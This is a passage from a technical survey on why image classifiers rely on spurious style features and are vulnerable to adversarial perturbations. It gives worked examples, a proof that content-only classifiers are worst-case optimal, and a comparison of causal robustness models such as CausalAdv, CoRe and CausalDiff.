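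Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, observed something similar in a real network. They added a line to one color channel of every CIFAR-10 picture, so the line did not predict the label, and made it brighter in the test pictures. A ResNet's accuracy fell by about 27% or more.

Training a classifier constrains the weights less than training a model to predict a number. Let $C$ be 1 for a cow and -1 for a dog, let $S$ be 1 for grass and -1 for sand, and let one pixel show $C$ and the other $S$. Every classifier with $w_1>|w_2|$ then labels all four combinations correctly, including one with weights 1 and 0.5. Ahuja and colleagues use essentially this example and prove that such a classifier remains accurate if the new pictures contain only combinations of content and style that appeared in training, even if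 their frequencies change. It can fail if the style moves beyond its training range. With weights 1 and 0.5, a cow on ground with $S=-3$ gets the score $1-1.5=-0.5$ and is labeled a dog. In a regression problem with recoverable content, ordinary training avoids this because the numerical targets fix the weights.

A classifier trained on a small dataset can also use style in place of content that hardly varies. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) studies targets that depend exactly on the content, when there are too few examples to determine the weights. For example, suppose the target is $2z_1+2z_2+2z_3$, the spurious feature is $s=z_1+2z_2-2z_3$, and only $z_1$ varies in the training data. Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit put 2 on $z_1$. With $s$, weights of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$ also fit, and the sum of squared weights falls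 from 4 to 2. The classifier then computes $2z_1+2z_2-2z_3$, which has the correct weight on $z_2$ but the wrong weight on $z_3$. Using the spurious feature can therefore raise or lower accuracy on new data, depending on which content varies there.

### How training itself favors style

Even when the data contain every combination of content and style, gradient descent takes a long time to discard a useful style cue. In the four-combination example, suppose that style matches the animal in a share $p$ of the pictures, so that most cows stand on grass. Let $a$ be the weight on content and $b$ the weight on style, both starting at 0. If training minimizes the average of $e^{-\text{score}}$, where the score is positive for a correct answer, the weights after time $t$ are

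$$a=\tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big] \qquad b=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}$$

The formulas follow because $a+b$ and $a-b$ evolve separately. The matching pictures drive $a+b$, and the exceptions drive $a-b$. With $p=0.9$, the weights on content and style are 2.02 and 0.92 at $t=10$, and 6.40 and 1.10 at $t=1{,}000$. The weight on style never shrinks, but its ratio to the weight on content falls because the weight on content grows faster. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$ the ratio is still 8%.

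Nagarajan and colleagues proved that this ratio falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$ for a class of easy tasks, and that it falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger. To test whether the same happens in neural networks, they built a training set in which every picture appears twice, once with a matching style and once with the opposite style. They copied the matching half until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Copying adds no new pictures, so any difference in the results must come from the training process. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in style, both on MNIST with an added channel and on CIFAR-10 with a colored line. This is strong evidence that frequency alone can make a network use style, although the CIFAR-10 set contained only about 5,000 distinct pictures and accuracy was low overall.

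Very long training doesn't always solve the problem. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the smallest weights that give every training picture a score of at least 1. Sometimes using style and memorizing the exceptions takes smaller weights than using content. Suppose that content is 1 for a cow and -1 for a dog, and style is 10 for grass and -10 for sand. Ten training pictures go against the usual pairing of cows with grass and dogs with sand. Each of these ten has its own pixel, which is 20 for a cow or -20 for a dog and zero in every other picture.

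| Solution | Content weight | Style weight | Weight on each private pixel | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest weights | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Both solutions give every training picture a score of exactly 1, but gradient descent tends toward the second, which has a tenth of the squared weight. A new picture of a cow on sand has no private pixel from the training pictures, so its score is $0.10-0.90=-0.80$ and the classifier labels it "dog", even though the first pixel of every picture clearly shows the animal.

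Puli and colleagues proved that a milder version of this happens with ordinary random noise in place of private pixels. In their simulation, one of 300 input values always gave the correct label, and a style value ten times larger matched the label 90% of the time. After training on 1,000 examples, a linear model classified all of them correctly. On test data in which style matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing. The model had fewer weights than examples, so the failure doesn't require an oversized network. The failure also persisted after 50,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was around $10^{-9}$.

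Their remedy is to discourage very large scores, so that all training examples get similar scores. In the simulation, the noise differs from example to example, and only a classifier that uses the content alone can give every example the same score. Loss functions based on this idea reduced reliance on style in several vision and language tasks without using any record of the style. The remedy doesn't help in the example with private pixels, where all the scores are already equal.

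The argument about exceptions applies to real pictures only if a few of them are much easier to fit than all of them. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more MNIST or CIFAR-10 pictures does require larger weights. Their theorem gives a minimum style weight that depends on the ratio of the weights needed for the exceptions to those needed for the whole set. If this ratio is 0.04 and style takes the values 1 and -1, the style weight is at least 0.6. Reversing a picture's style then lowers its score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any picture that had a score of 1.

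Other work identifies conditions that make reliance on style more likely. In the simulations in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), these conditions are a network with more parameters than it needs, 90% of examples following the usual pairing, and content features that are much noisier than the style features. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that if the style feature is less noisy relative to its strength than the content feature, a network's output on the typical examples depends almost entirely on style early in training, even if content predicts the label better.

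### Vulnerability without a style variable

These mechanisms explain why a network might use style, but networks can also become vulnerable to small perturbations when the data contain no style. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyze pictures made of patches. A few patches show a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many others show a weak one, such as a faint fur texture. Both features depend only on the class, so both count as content in the causal models.

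Ordinary training mostly learns the feature with the larger sum of cubed strengths over its patches, roughly speaking. Suppose one patch has a feature of strength 10 and 100,000 patches have a feature of strength 1. The sums are 1,000 and 100,000, so training mostly learns the weak feature. An attacker with a budget of about 1 can then replace the weak feature in every patch with that of another class. Li and Li prove that adversarial training suppresses learning of the weak feature and strengthens learning of the strong one. The proof covers a two-layer network and idealized images, but experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) agree with it.

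*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) models two classes that each consist of several clusters, as if "cow" and "dog" each covered many breeds. Gradient descent on a two-layer network averages the cluster centers of each class instead of learning each center separately. A linear classifier that averages in the same way illustrates why this makes the network vulnerable to small perturbations. With 10,000 pixels and 100 clusters whose centers have length 100 and are perpendicular to one another, this classifier gives a center a score of 10,000. Its weight vector has length 1,000, so a perturbation of length 10 can bring the score to zero. The centers are about 141 apart, so a classifier that recognized each cluster separately could withstand perturbations of up to about 70.

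Training with a separate label for each cluster fixes the problem in theory, and more detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. In this model, one can explain every perturbation without referring to lighting, background or any correlation between style and label.

### What this implies for the causal models

CausalAdv traces vulnerability to the path S → X ← C → Y. In the two-pixel images, that path carries information only when noise hides the content, so Zhang and colleagues must also assume that photographs lose information about content. That assumption is more plausible for attacked images than for natural ones. After an attack on the mixed pixels, subtracting one pixel from the other recovers the coat only to within $2\epsilon$, so the attack destroys some information about it. Adversarial training can therefore increase reliance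 on backgrounds for much the same reason that noise does in the confounded version.

Deep CAMA's exposure example is close to the mixed version. Changing the exposure adds the same amount to both brightness values, so their difference, 0.2 for cows and -0.1 for dogs, always identifies the animal. An ordinary classifier fails because its training pictures all had the same exposure. The failure on shifted digits probably has the same cause, since every MNIST digit in the training set is centered. These gaps in the training data explain why adapting to shifted test digits helped so much.

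CoRe's penalty raises the error in only one of the two cases. With mixed pixels, two pictures of the same animal differ only in the light, so an unlimited penalty forces the weights to 1 and -1, which cancel the light and still predict perfectly. With noisy mixed pixels, the noise also differs between pictures of the same animal, and CoRe treats it as style. An unlimited penalty then drives both weights to zero, and the error rises from 0.33 to 1. A moderate penalty gives a result in between. In the experiment with eyeglasses, the penalty also raised the ordinary test error, although glasses are usually easy to see. If the photographs preserve this content, the increase comes from what the network learned and not from a necessary trade-off.

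The model of von Kügelgen and colleagues assumes that content can be recovered from the image. If the label depends only on content, a classifier in this model can rely on style only because of limited data or imperfect training.

The adjustment in CausalIB and in the method of Tang, Tao and Zhang is also unnecessary when content is recoverable. Suppose a common cause, such as the place, links style and content, and content determines the label. The adjustment averages $P(Y\mid x,s)$ over styles. If content is recoverable, each of these terms equals $P(Y\mid x)$ wherever it is defined, so their average does too, and the adjustment changes nothing even though style and label are confounded.

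The same distinction determines which changes in the hidden variables matter for CADE. Reversing the correlation between coat and light changes their joint distribution in both the separate and the noisy confounded version. With separate pixels, the best prediction for a given picture remains $x_1$, but in the noisy confounded version it changes from $0.16x_1+0.76x_2$ to $0.16x_1-0.76x_2$.

CausalDiff's objective gave the same score to a content factor that held only the animal and to one that also held the ground, because the picture showed both clearly. With noisy, confounded pixels, the objective would favor putting the light into the content factor. The term that rewards predicting the label favors this because the first pixel alone provides 0.5 bits of information about the coat, while both pixels together provide 1.32 bits. The penalty on overlap favors it by another 0.37 bits, because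 two separate factors would be correlated. CausalDiff's graph rules out this case by assuming that content and style are independent, but real photographs need not satisfy that assumption.

The bottleneck that CausalDiff and CausalIB both use has a related weakness. Ahuja and colleagues prove that favoring representations with little information helps a classifier ignore style when the content is fully informative. In one such simulation, adding the bottleneck reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.00. But they also describe a case where the content is two coin tosses, the label depends on the tosses and some noise, and a style variable predicts the label better than the tosses do. The style takes one bit to store and the content takes two, so a bottleneck keeps the style and discards the content. To prevent this, they also require the same classifier to be the best one in several training environments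 where the link between style and label differs.

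## Where the label comes from and what the robust classifier is

A classifier gains nothing from style if the image reveals its content and the label depends only on that content. The published models differ in what the label depends on. In CausalAdv and CausalDiff, the content causes the label. In CoRe and deep CAMA, the object's class causes the image. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note in a footnote that the image is a cause of the label if a person classifies an existing picture. They prefer to model the class as a cause of the image when the label refers to the real object, for example when researchers ask people to take pictures of particular things. MNIST is close to that case, because many of its writers filled in forms that told them which digits to write.

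### Which probabilities survive a change of style

Suppose a thumbnail shows only whether an animal is large or small and whether it stands on grass or sand. Size is the content, the ground is the style, and the label is "cow" or "dog". The labels could arise in three ways.

- The class causes the image. Half the animals are cows. Eight cows in ten are large, and eight dogs in ten are small. Nine cows in ten stand on grass and nine dogs in ten on sand, whatever their size.
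- The content causes the label. Half the animals are large. Nine large animals in ten stand on grass, and nine small ones in ten on sand. A clerk who knows only an animal's size files eight large animals in ten as cows and eight small ones in ten as dogs.
- A person labels the finished image. The animals stand where they do in the clerk's case, and an annotator who sees only the thumbnail writes "cow" for 95% of large animals on grass, 40% of large animals on sand, 60% of small animals on grass and 5% of small animals on sand.

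Now someone reverses the pairing, so that only one in ten cows, or one in ten large animals, stands on grass. The table gives the share of large animals labeled "cow".

| Source of the label | Grass, usual pairing | Sand, usual pairing | Grass, reversed | Sand, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class causes image | 97% | 31% | 31% | 97% |
| Content causes label | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Person labels image | 95% | 40% | 95% | 40% |

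When the class causes the image, the reversal preserves how each class looks, $P(C\mid Y)$, which here is the share of cows that are large, but it changes $P(Y\mid X)$. When the content causes the label, the reversal preserves $P(Y\mid C)$. When a person labels the image, the reversal preserves $P(Y\mid X)$, because the annotator labels a given thumbnail the same way however common it is.

These probabilities lead to different classifiers. In the class-first case, combining $P(C\mid Y)$ with the class frequencies through Bayes' rule gives a classifier that labels large animals "cow" and is 80% accurate under both pairings. A classifier fitted to the usual pairing would follow the ground instead, and its accuracy would drop from 90% to 10% when the pairing is reversed. In the clerk's case, classifying by size is again 80% accurate, and no other classifier does better under either pairing.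 For the annotator's labels, however, the ground is the better predictor even after the reversal, with 63.5% accuracy compared with 45.5% for size.

The class-first and content-first cases differ when the frequencies change. If the share of cows falls to one animal in ten, a large animal is a cow with probability 0.31, so the best label for it becomes "dog". If large animals become rare in the clerk's case, the clerk still files 80% of them as cows.

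The direction of the arrows also determines how to check whether a classifier ignores style. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) derives conditions that a classifier must meet if changing only the style never changes its output. If the label causes the image, the classifier's predictions must be independent of style within each class. If the image causes the label and a confounder links label and style, the predictions must be independent of style overall. Using the wrong check can penalize a good classifier. For example, when the label causes the image, the size classifier labels 74% of the animals on grass as cows, but only 26% of those on sand, because cows are more common on grass. Among cows alone, it labels 80% correctly on either ground.

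### What an attacker who knows the label can change

Suppose an attacker in the class-first case puts every cow on sand and every dog on grass. The animals haven't changed, so every label stays correct. This attack is an extreme version of $P(S\mid Y)$, which the class-first model already allows to vary. Deep CAMA is narrower because, for measured variables, Zhang, Zhang and Li count a manipulation as valid only if its mechanism is independent, which rules out this attacker.

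The clerk's case is less obvious because the label is partly random. An attacker could read the clerk's files and put all the animals labeled "cow", and only those, on sand. The ground would then match the label even where the clerk made a mistake, so a classifier that answers "cow" for sand would always be right, although content alone causes the label. If the attacker did the opposite, that classifier would always be wrong. The size classifier stays at 80% in both cases, since the attacker changes neither the sizes nor the files.

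When a person labels the images, an attacked image has both its original label and the label the person would give it after the attack. Suppose an annotator labels a large animal on grass "cow", but would do so only 40% of the time after an attacker changes the grass to sand. A classifier that answers "dog" for the edited image is wrong by the original label but probably right by the new one. CausalAdv defines the correct label as the original one, even when it no longer fits the image. Predicting the new label requires information about how people label attacked images, which a training set of natural images does not contain.

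### Why a content-only classifier is best in the worst case

Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of distributions that an attacker can produce by changing the style. Let $R$ be the lowest expected loss that any rule could achieve if it saw the content directly, and let $q^*$ be the rule that achieves it:

$$R=\min_q \mathbb E\big[L(q(C),Y)\big]$$

The argument needs three conditions.

- Recoverable content: one function $h$ computes the content from the image, $C=h(X)$, under every distribution in $\mathcal P$.
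- Fixed content and label: the joint distribution $P(C,Y)$ is the same throughout $\mathcal P$.
- Independent style: $\mathcal P$ contains a distribution $P^*$ in which the style and the image noise $U_X$ are independent of content and label.

The content-only classifier is $f^*(x)=q^*(h(x))$. Its loss is the same under every distribution in the set, because it depends only on content and label:

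$$\mathbb E_P\big[L(f^*(X),Y)\big]=\mathbb E_P\big[L(q^*(C),Y)\big]=R \quad\text{for every } P\in\mathcal P$$

Now take any other classifier $f$, which may use style, and consider its loss under $P^*$. Since $X=g(C,S,U_X)$, we can average over content and label first and over style and noise afterwards:

$$\mathbb E_{P^*}\big[L(f(X),Y)\big]=\mathbb E_{s,u}\Big[\mathbb E_{C,Y}\big[L(f(g(C,s,u)),Y)\big]\Big]\ge R$$

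For a fixed style $s$ and noise $u$, the prediction $f(g(C,s,u))$ depends only on content, so its loss is at least $R$. The average loss is therefore also at least $R$. Every classifier then has a worst-case loss of at least $R$, and $f^*$ achieves exactly $R$.

The proof doesn't use the direction of the arrow between content and label, so it covers both the class-first and the content-first models. It also works if $P^*$ satisfies a weaker requirement, that style and image noise give no further information about the label once the content is known. In CausalAdv's graph, the natural distribution already satisfies this requirement.

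The argument covers pixel perturbations if we treat them as part of the style and the content can still be recovered from the attacked picture. In the two-number pictures used above for CausalAdv, the outline still identifies every attacked animal, so the outline classifier is the robust one. For photographs, the proof doesn't show how to find $h$, and finding it is most of the practical problem.

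### The same argument in causal prediction

Statisticians developed this reasoning for predictions from measured variables. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits Haavelmo with formalizing the idea that a model based on a target's direct causes stays valid when interventions change variables other than the target. It also shows that if interventions can set every variable except the target to any value, the causal function is the only predictor with the lowest worst-case loss. Conversely, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) characterizes the causal parameter of a linear model as the solution of a worst-case problem.

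In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) replaced the direct causes with any set of variables that predicts the target in the same way in every setting. Their predictor has the lowest worst-case squared loss over all distributions that keep this relation. That family is large enough to include distributions in which the remaining variables are pure noise, so it satisfies the independence condition automatically. They stress that nobody can test from the training data whether the relation will hold in a new setting.

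A single intervention that removes confounding is enough to make the causal function optimal in the worst case. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) considers a target that equals a function of the measured variables plus noise, where a hidden confounder links the noise to those variables. A predictor's squared loss then has three parts: its distance from the causal function, the variance of the noise, and a cross term due to the confounder. An intervention that removes the confounding makes the cross term zero, so no function has a lower loss than the causal function under that intervention. The causal function's loss is the same under every intervention the paper allows, so no function has a lower worst-case loss either.

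Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen name two obstacles to using such results for images. The image is usually an effect of the class rather than a cause of it, and one wants protection only against changes in style. The proof above avoids both obstacles by replacing the direct causes with the content, but it assumes that the content is recoverable.

A trainer can approximate $P^*$ by balancing the data. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this by weighting each picture by $P(y)/P(y\mid s)$. In the class-first example, a cow on grass gets weight $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ and a cow on sand gets $0.5/0.1=5$. With these weights, the ground no longer predicts the class. The method requires a record of each picture's style, or a model that estimates it.

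*Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) proves that the best classifier on balanced data is also best in the worst case. One step of the proof replaces $P(Y\mid X)$ with $P(Y\mid X,S)$, which is valid only if the style $S$ gives no information about the label $Y$ beyond what the image $X$ gives. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) finds that one predictor is best on balanced data and has the same loss for every style within a class, provided that the link between style and label is purely spurious and the classes are equally common. Balancing does not suit every causal graph. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) separates the parts of an image linked only to the label, only to the style, or to both, and for one graph it recommends a regularization penalty without balancing first.

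### When the image hides part of the content

If the content is not recoverable, the classifier that is best under independent style may not be the best in the worst case. The noisy mixed pixels from the previous section, $C+S$ and $S+N$, show this. With independent coat and light, the best weights were 2/3 and -1/3, with an error of 0.33. When coat and light have correlation $\rho$, the error of these weights is $(3-2\rho)/9$, which is 0.53 at $\rho=-0.9$. The weights 1/2 and -1/2 cancel the light, so their error is 0.50 at every correlation.

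Neither choice is best if the correlation can lie anywhere between -0.9 and 0.9. The weights 0.74 and -0.49 keep the error at or below 0.49 over this range. They are the best weights for $\rho=-0.9$, so the hardest distribution is now the one with the strongest negative correlation instead of the independent one. The predictor with the lowest worst-case error therefore uses some style, though the gain over ignoring it is tiny.

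Puli and colleagues found a more serious version of this failure. When features mix label and style, the best predictor on the independent distribution can do worse on another distribution than a predictor that doesn't use the image at all. So they consider only representations with the following property on the independent distribution: if you know the representation, also knowing the style tells you nothing more about the label. In the example with noisy mixed pixels, the difference between the pixels is such a representation. They prove that the most informative of these representations does at least as well as any other on every distribution in their family. The guarantee does not cover predictors outside that class, such as the one with weights 0.74 and -0.49.

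A classifier that ignores everything an attacker can influence may discard too much information. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to photographs. A fair coin toss decides whether the animal is a cow or a dog, and the attacker decides whether to blur the picture, perhaps depending on the animal. In a sharp picture the visible outline always matches the animal, and in a blurred one it is wrong with probability $p$. The blur affects the outline, so this classifier ignores the outline and can only give each animal probability 1/2. Its expected Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, is 0.25. Another classifier uses the outline, giving the animal it shows probability 1 in a sharp picture and $1-p$ in a blurred one. Its expected score is at most $p(1-p)$ under every attack, which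 is 0.09 for $p=0.1$.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* makes a similar point with a feature that is present only if both the label and the style are present. Suppose a night camera records a shape only if the animal is a cow and a lamp is on. Turning the lamp off removes the shape, so a classifier whose answer must not depend on the lamp has to ignore the shape. But if there is a shape, the animal must be a cow. If cows and dogs are equally common, answering "cow" when there is a shape and "dog" otherwise is at least as accurate as always giving the same answer, and more accurate if the lamp is on for some of the cows.

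### When a change of style changes the label

Blur is an ordinary change of style, but it can change the labels annotators give, because they may rely on the ground when they can't make out the animal. The animals are the same, but the joint distribution of content and label has changed, so the content-only classifier's loss is no longer constant. In the thumbnail example, the annotator labels 95% of the large animals "cow" if they all stand on grass, but only 40% if they all stand on sand.

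A researcher can respond by taking the label from the object itself, for instance by asking the photographer what the animal was. The label then stays fixed by definition, but the classifier may have to give an answer that nobody could work out from the picture. Or the researcher can accept the annotator's label and treat anything that influences it as content, including the ground. Adding a direct arrow from style to label, as CausalIB does, makes the labels depend on style but doesn't specify which of these two labels the classifier should predict.

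The joint distribution can also change harmlessly. If the clerk's files come to contain more small animals, the size classifier's loss may change, but $P(Y\mid C)$ does not, so the classifier may still be the best one. Kühne and colleagues give a condition under which the stable predictor is optimal in the worst case in their setting. For every distribution the attacker can produce, the attacker must also be able to produce one with the same distribution of the stable variables (size, in the clerk's example) in which the manipulated variables and their effects add no information about the label. The stable predictor has the same loss on both distributions, and no predictor does better on the second, so none can have a lower worst-case loss.

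### When the attacker cannot break the link

In the class-first example, suppose the ground can match the animal in 85% to 95% of the pictures. A classifier that follows the ground is then right at least 85% of the time, while the size classifier, which uses only content, is right only 80% of the time. The content-only classifier is not the best here because the set of distributions does not include the one in which the ground is independent of the animal. It becomes a best choice once the match can fall to 80%, so including the independent distribution is sufficient to make it a best choice, but not always necessary.

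Using the link assumes that the attack is limited. If the pairing reverses, the ground classifier is right only 10% of the time. For their regression model, Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor designed for a given set of interventions does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case on any subset of them, but may do worse on a set that includes other interventions. They also prove that the mean squared difference between a better predictor and the causal function is at most four times the variance of the noise in the target, so there is little to gain when the target has little noise.

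In CoRe, this limit is $\xi$, the permitted size of the style shift. For small $\xi$, the set may not contain the independent distribution, and the finite penalty in Theorem 2 lets the classifier use style to some extent.

Kühne and colleagues study a setting with the same sequence as an adversarial attack, in which someone publishes a predictor and someone else then chooses an intervention in response. The second person need not be hostile. A driver who knows an insurer's formula might choose a different color of car to get a lower premium, which changes the prediction but not the risk of an accident. The insurer's loss is never higher than the worst-case loss over all permitted interventions, so a worst-case guarantee holds whatever the driver's motive, although it may be too cautious.

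Kühne and colleagues tested this on a physical tunnel with colored lights and sensors. The predictor estimated a yes-or-no quantity derived from one infrared sensor, while the opponent chose among up to 49 settings that affected two other sensors. When the opponent had many settings to choose from, the predictor that used all the measurements had the highest error. A method that selected measurements by how stably they predicted the quantity across three training settings had the lowest error, or tied for it, except when the opponent had almost no choice. It also beat the predictor based on the documented causal graph, which left out two useful sensors. They suspect that the graph lacked a hidden common cause, such as background light. A similar mistake in the graph would be harder to notice with photographs.

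Using every stable variable is not always optimal, even with the correct graph. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a graphical condition under which it is optimal and a counterexample in which it is not.

### The models compared

The model of von Kügelgen and colleagues comes closest to meeting the assumptions of the worst-case argument, because it assumes that content can be recovered. CausalAdv and CausalDiff have the right kind of label but do not make this assumption, and the attacks in their experiments change pixels. In CausalAdv, Zhang and colleagues also try to preserve the natural relation between label and style, whereas the content-only classifier does not use it.

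Deep CAMA's classifier adapts to the manipulation, so its response to a given image is not fixed and the argument does not apply to it directly. In CADE's linear example, the best predictor depends on which variables the attacker can change. In the table, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the attacked classifier.

| Model | Graph | Source of the label | Content and style | Variable attacked | Adversarial distribution | Robust classifier |
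|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | C → X ← S, C → Y; X, Y and θ → E | Content | Independent | Perturbation E | Images X + E with their original labels, for one classifier | Keeps the natural and adversarial label distributions close |
| Deep CAMA | Y, Z and M → X | Class, which causes the image | Independent once someone sets M | Manipulable causes M | Images with the original Y and Z and a new M | Bayes' rule classifier that adapts to M at test time |
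| CoRe | Y → C → X and Y → S → X, plus object identity and domain | Class, which causes the image | Dependent through class and object | Style S | Worst distribution within style distance ξ | Lowest worst-case loss, approximated with a variance penalty |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | C → S, C → X ← S | None in training; content, if later tasks depend on it | Dependent, since content causes style | Style S, by extension | Not defined; the equations suggest the worst permitted style | Uses only the learned content |
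| ReLIC | C → X ← S, C → labels of later tasks | Content | Independent | Style S, through augmentation | Not defined | Gives the same predictions for all augmentations |
| CausalIB and CiiV | S → X → Y, S → Y | Image and style | No separate content; style is a confounder | Pixels of X | Images that exploit the gap between $P(Y\mid X)$ and $P(Y\mid do(X))$ | Approximates $P(Y\mid do(X))$ |
| CADE | Supplied by the user | A variable in the graph | Whatever the graph implies | Effects and co-parents of the label | Counterfactual examples with recomputed consequences | In the linear example, uses only the label's causes |
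| CausalDiff | C → X ← S, C → Y | Content | Independent | Pixels, outside the graph | Not modeled | Classifies the content factor inferred after purification |
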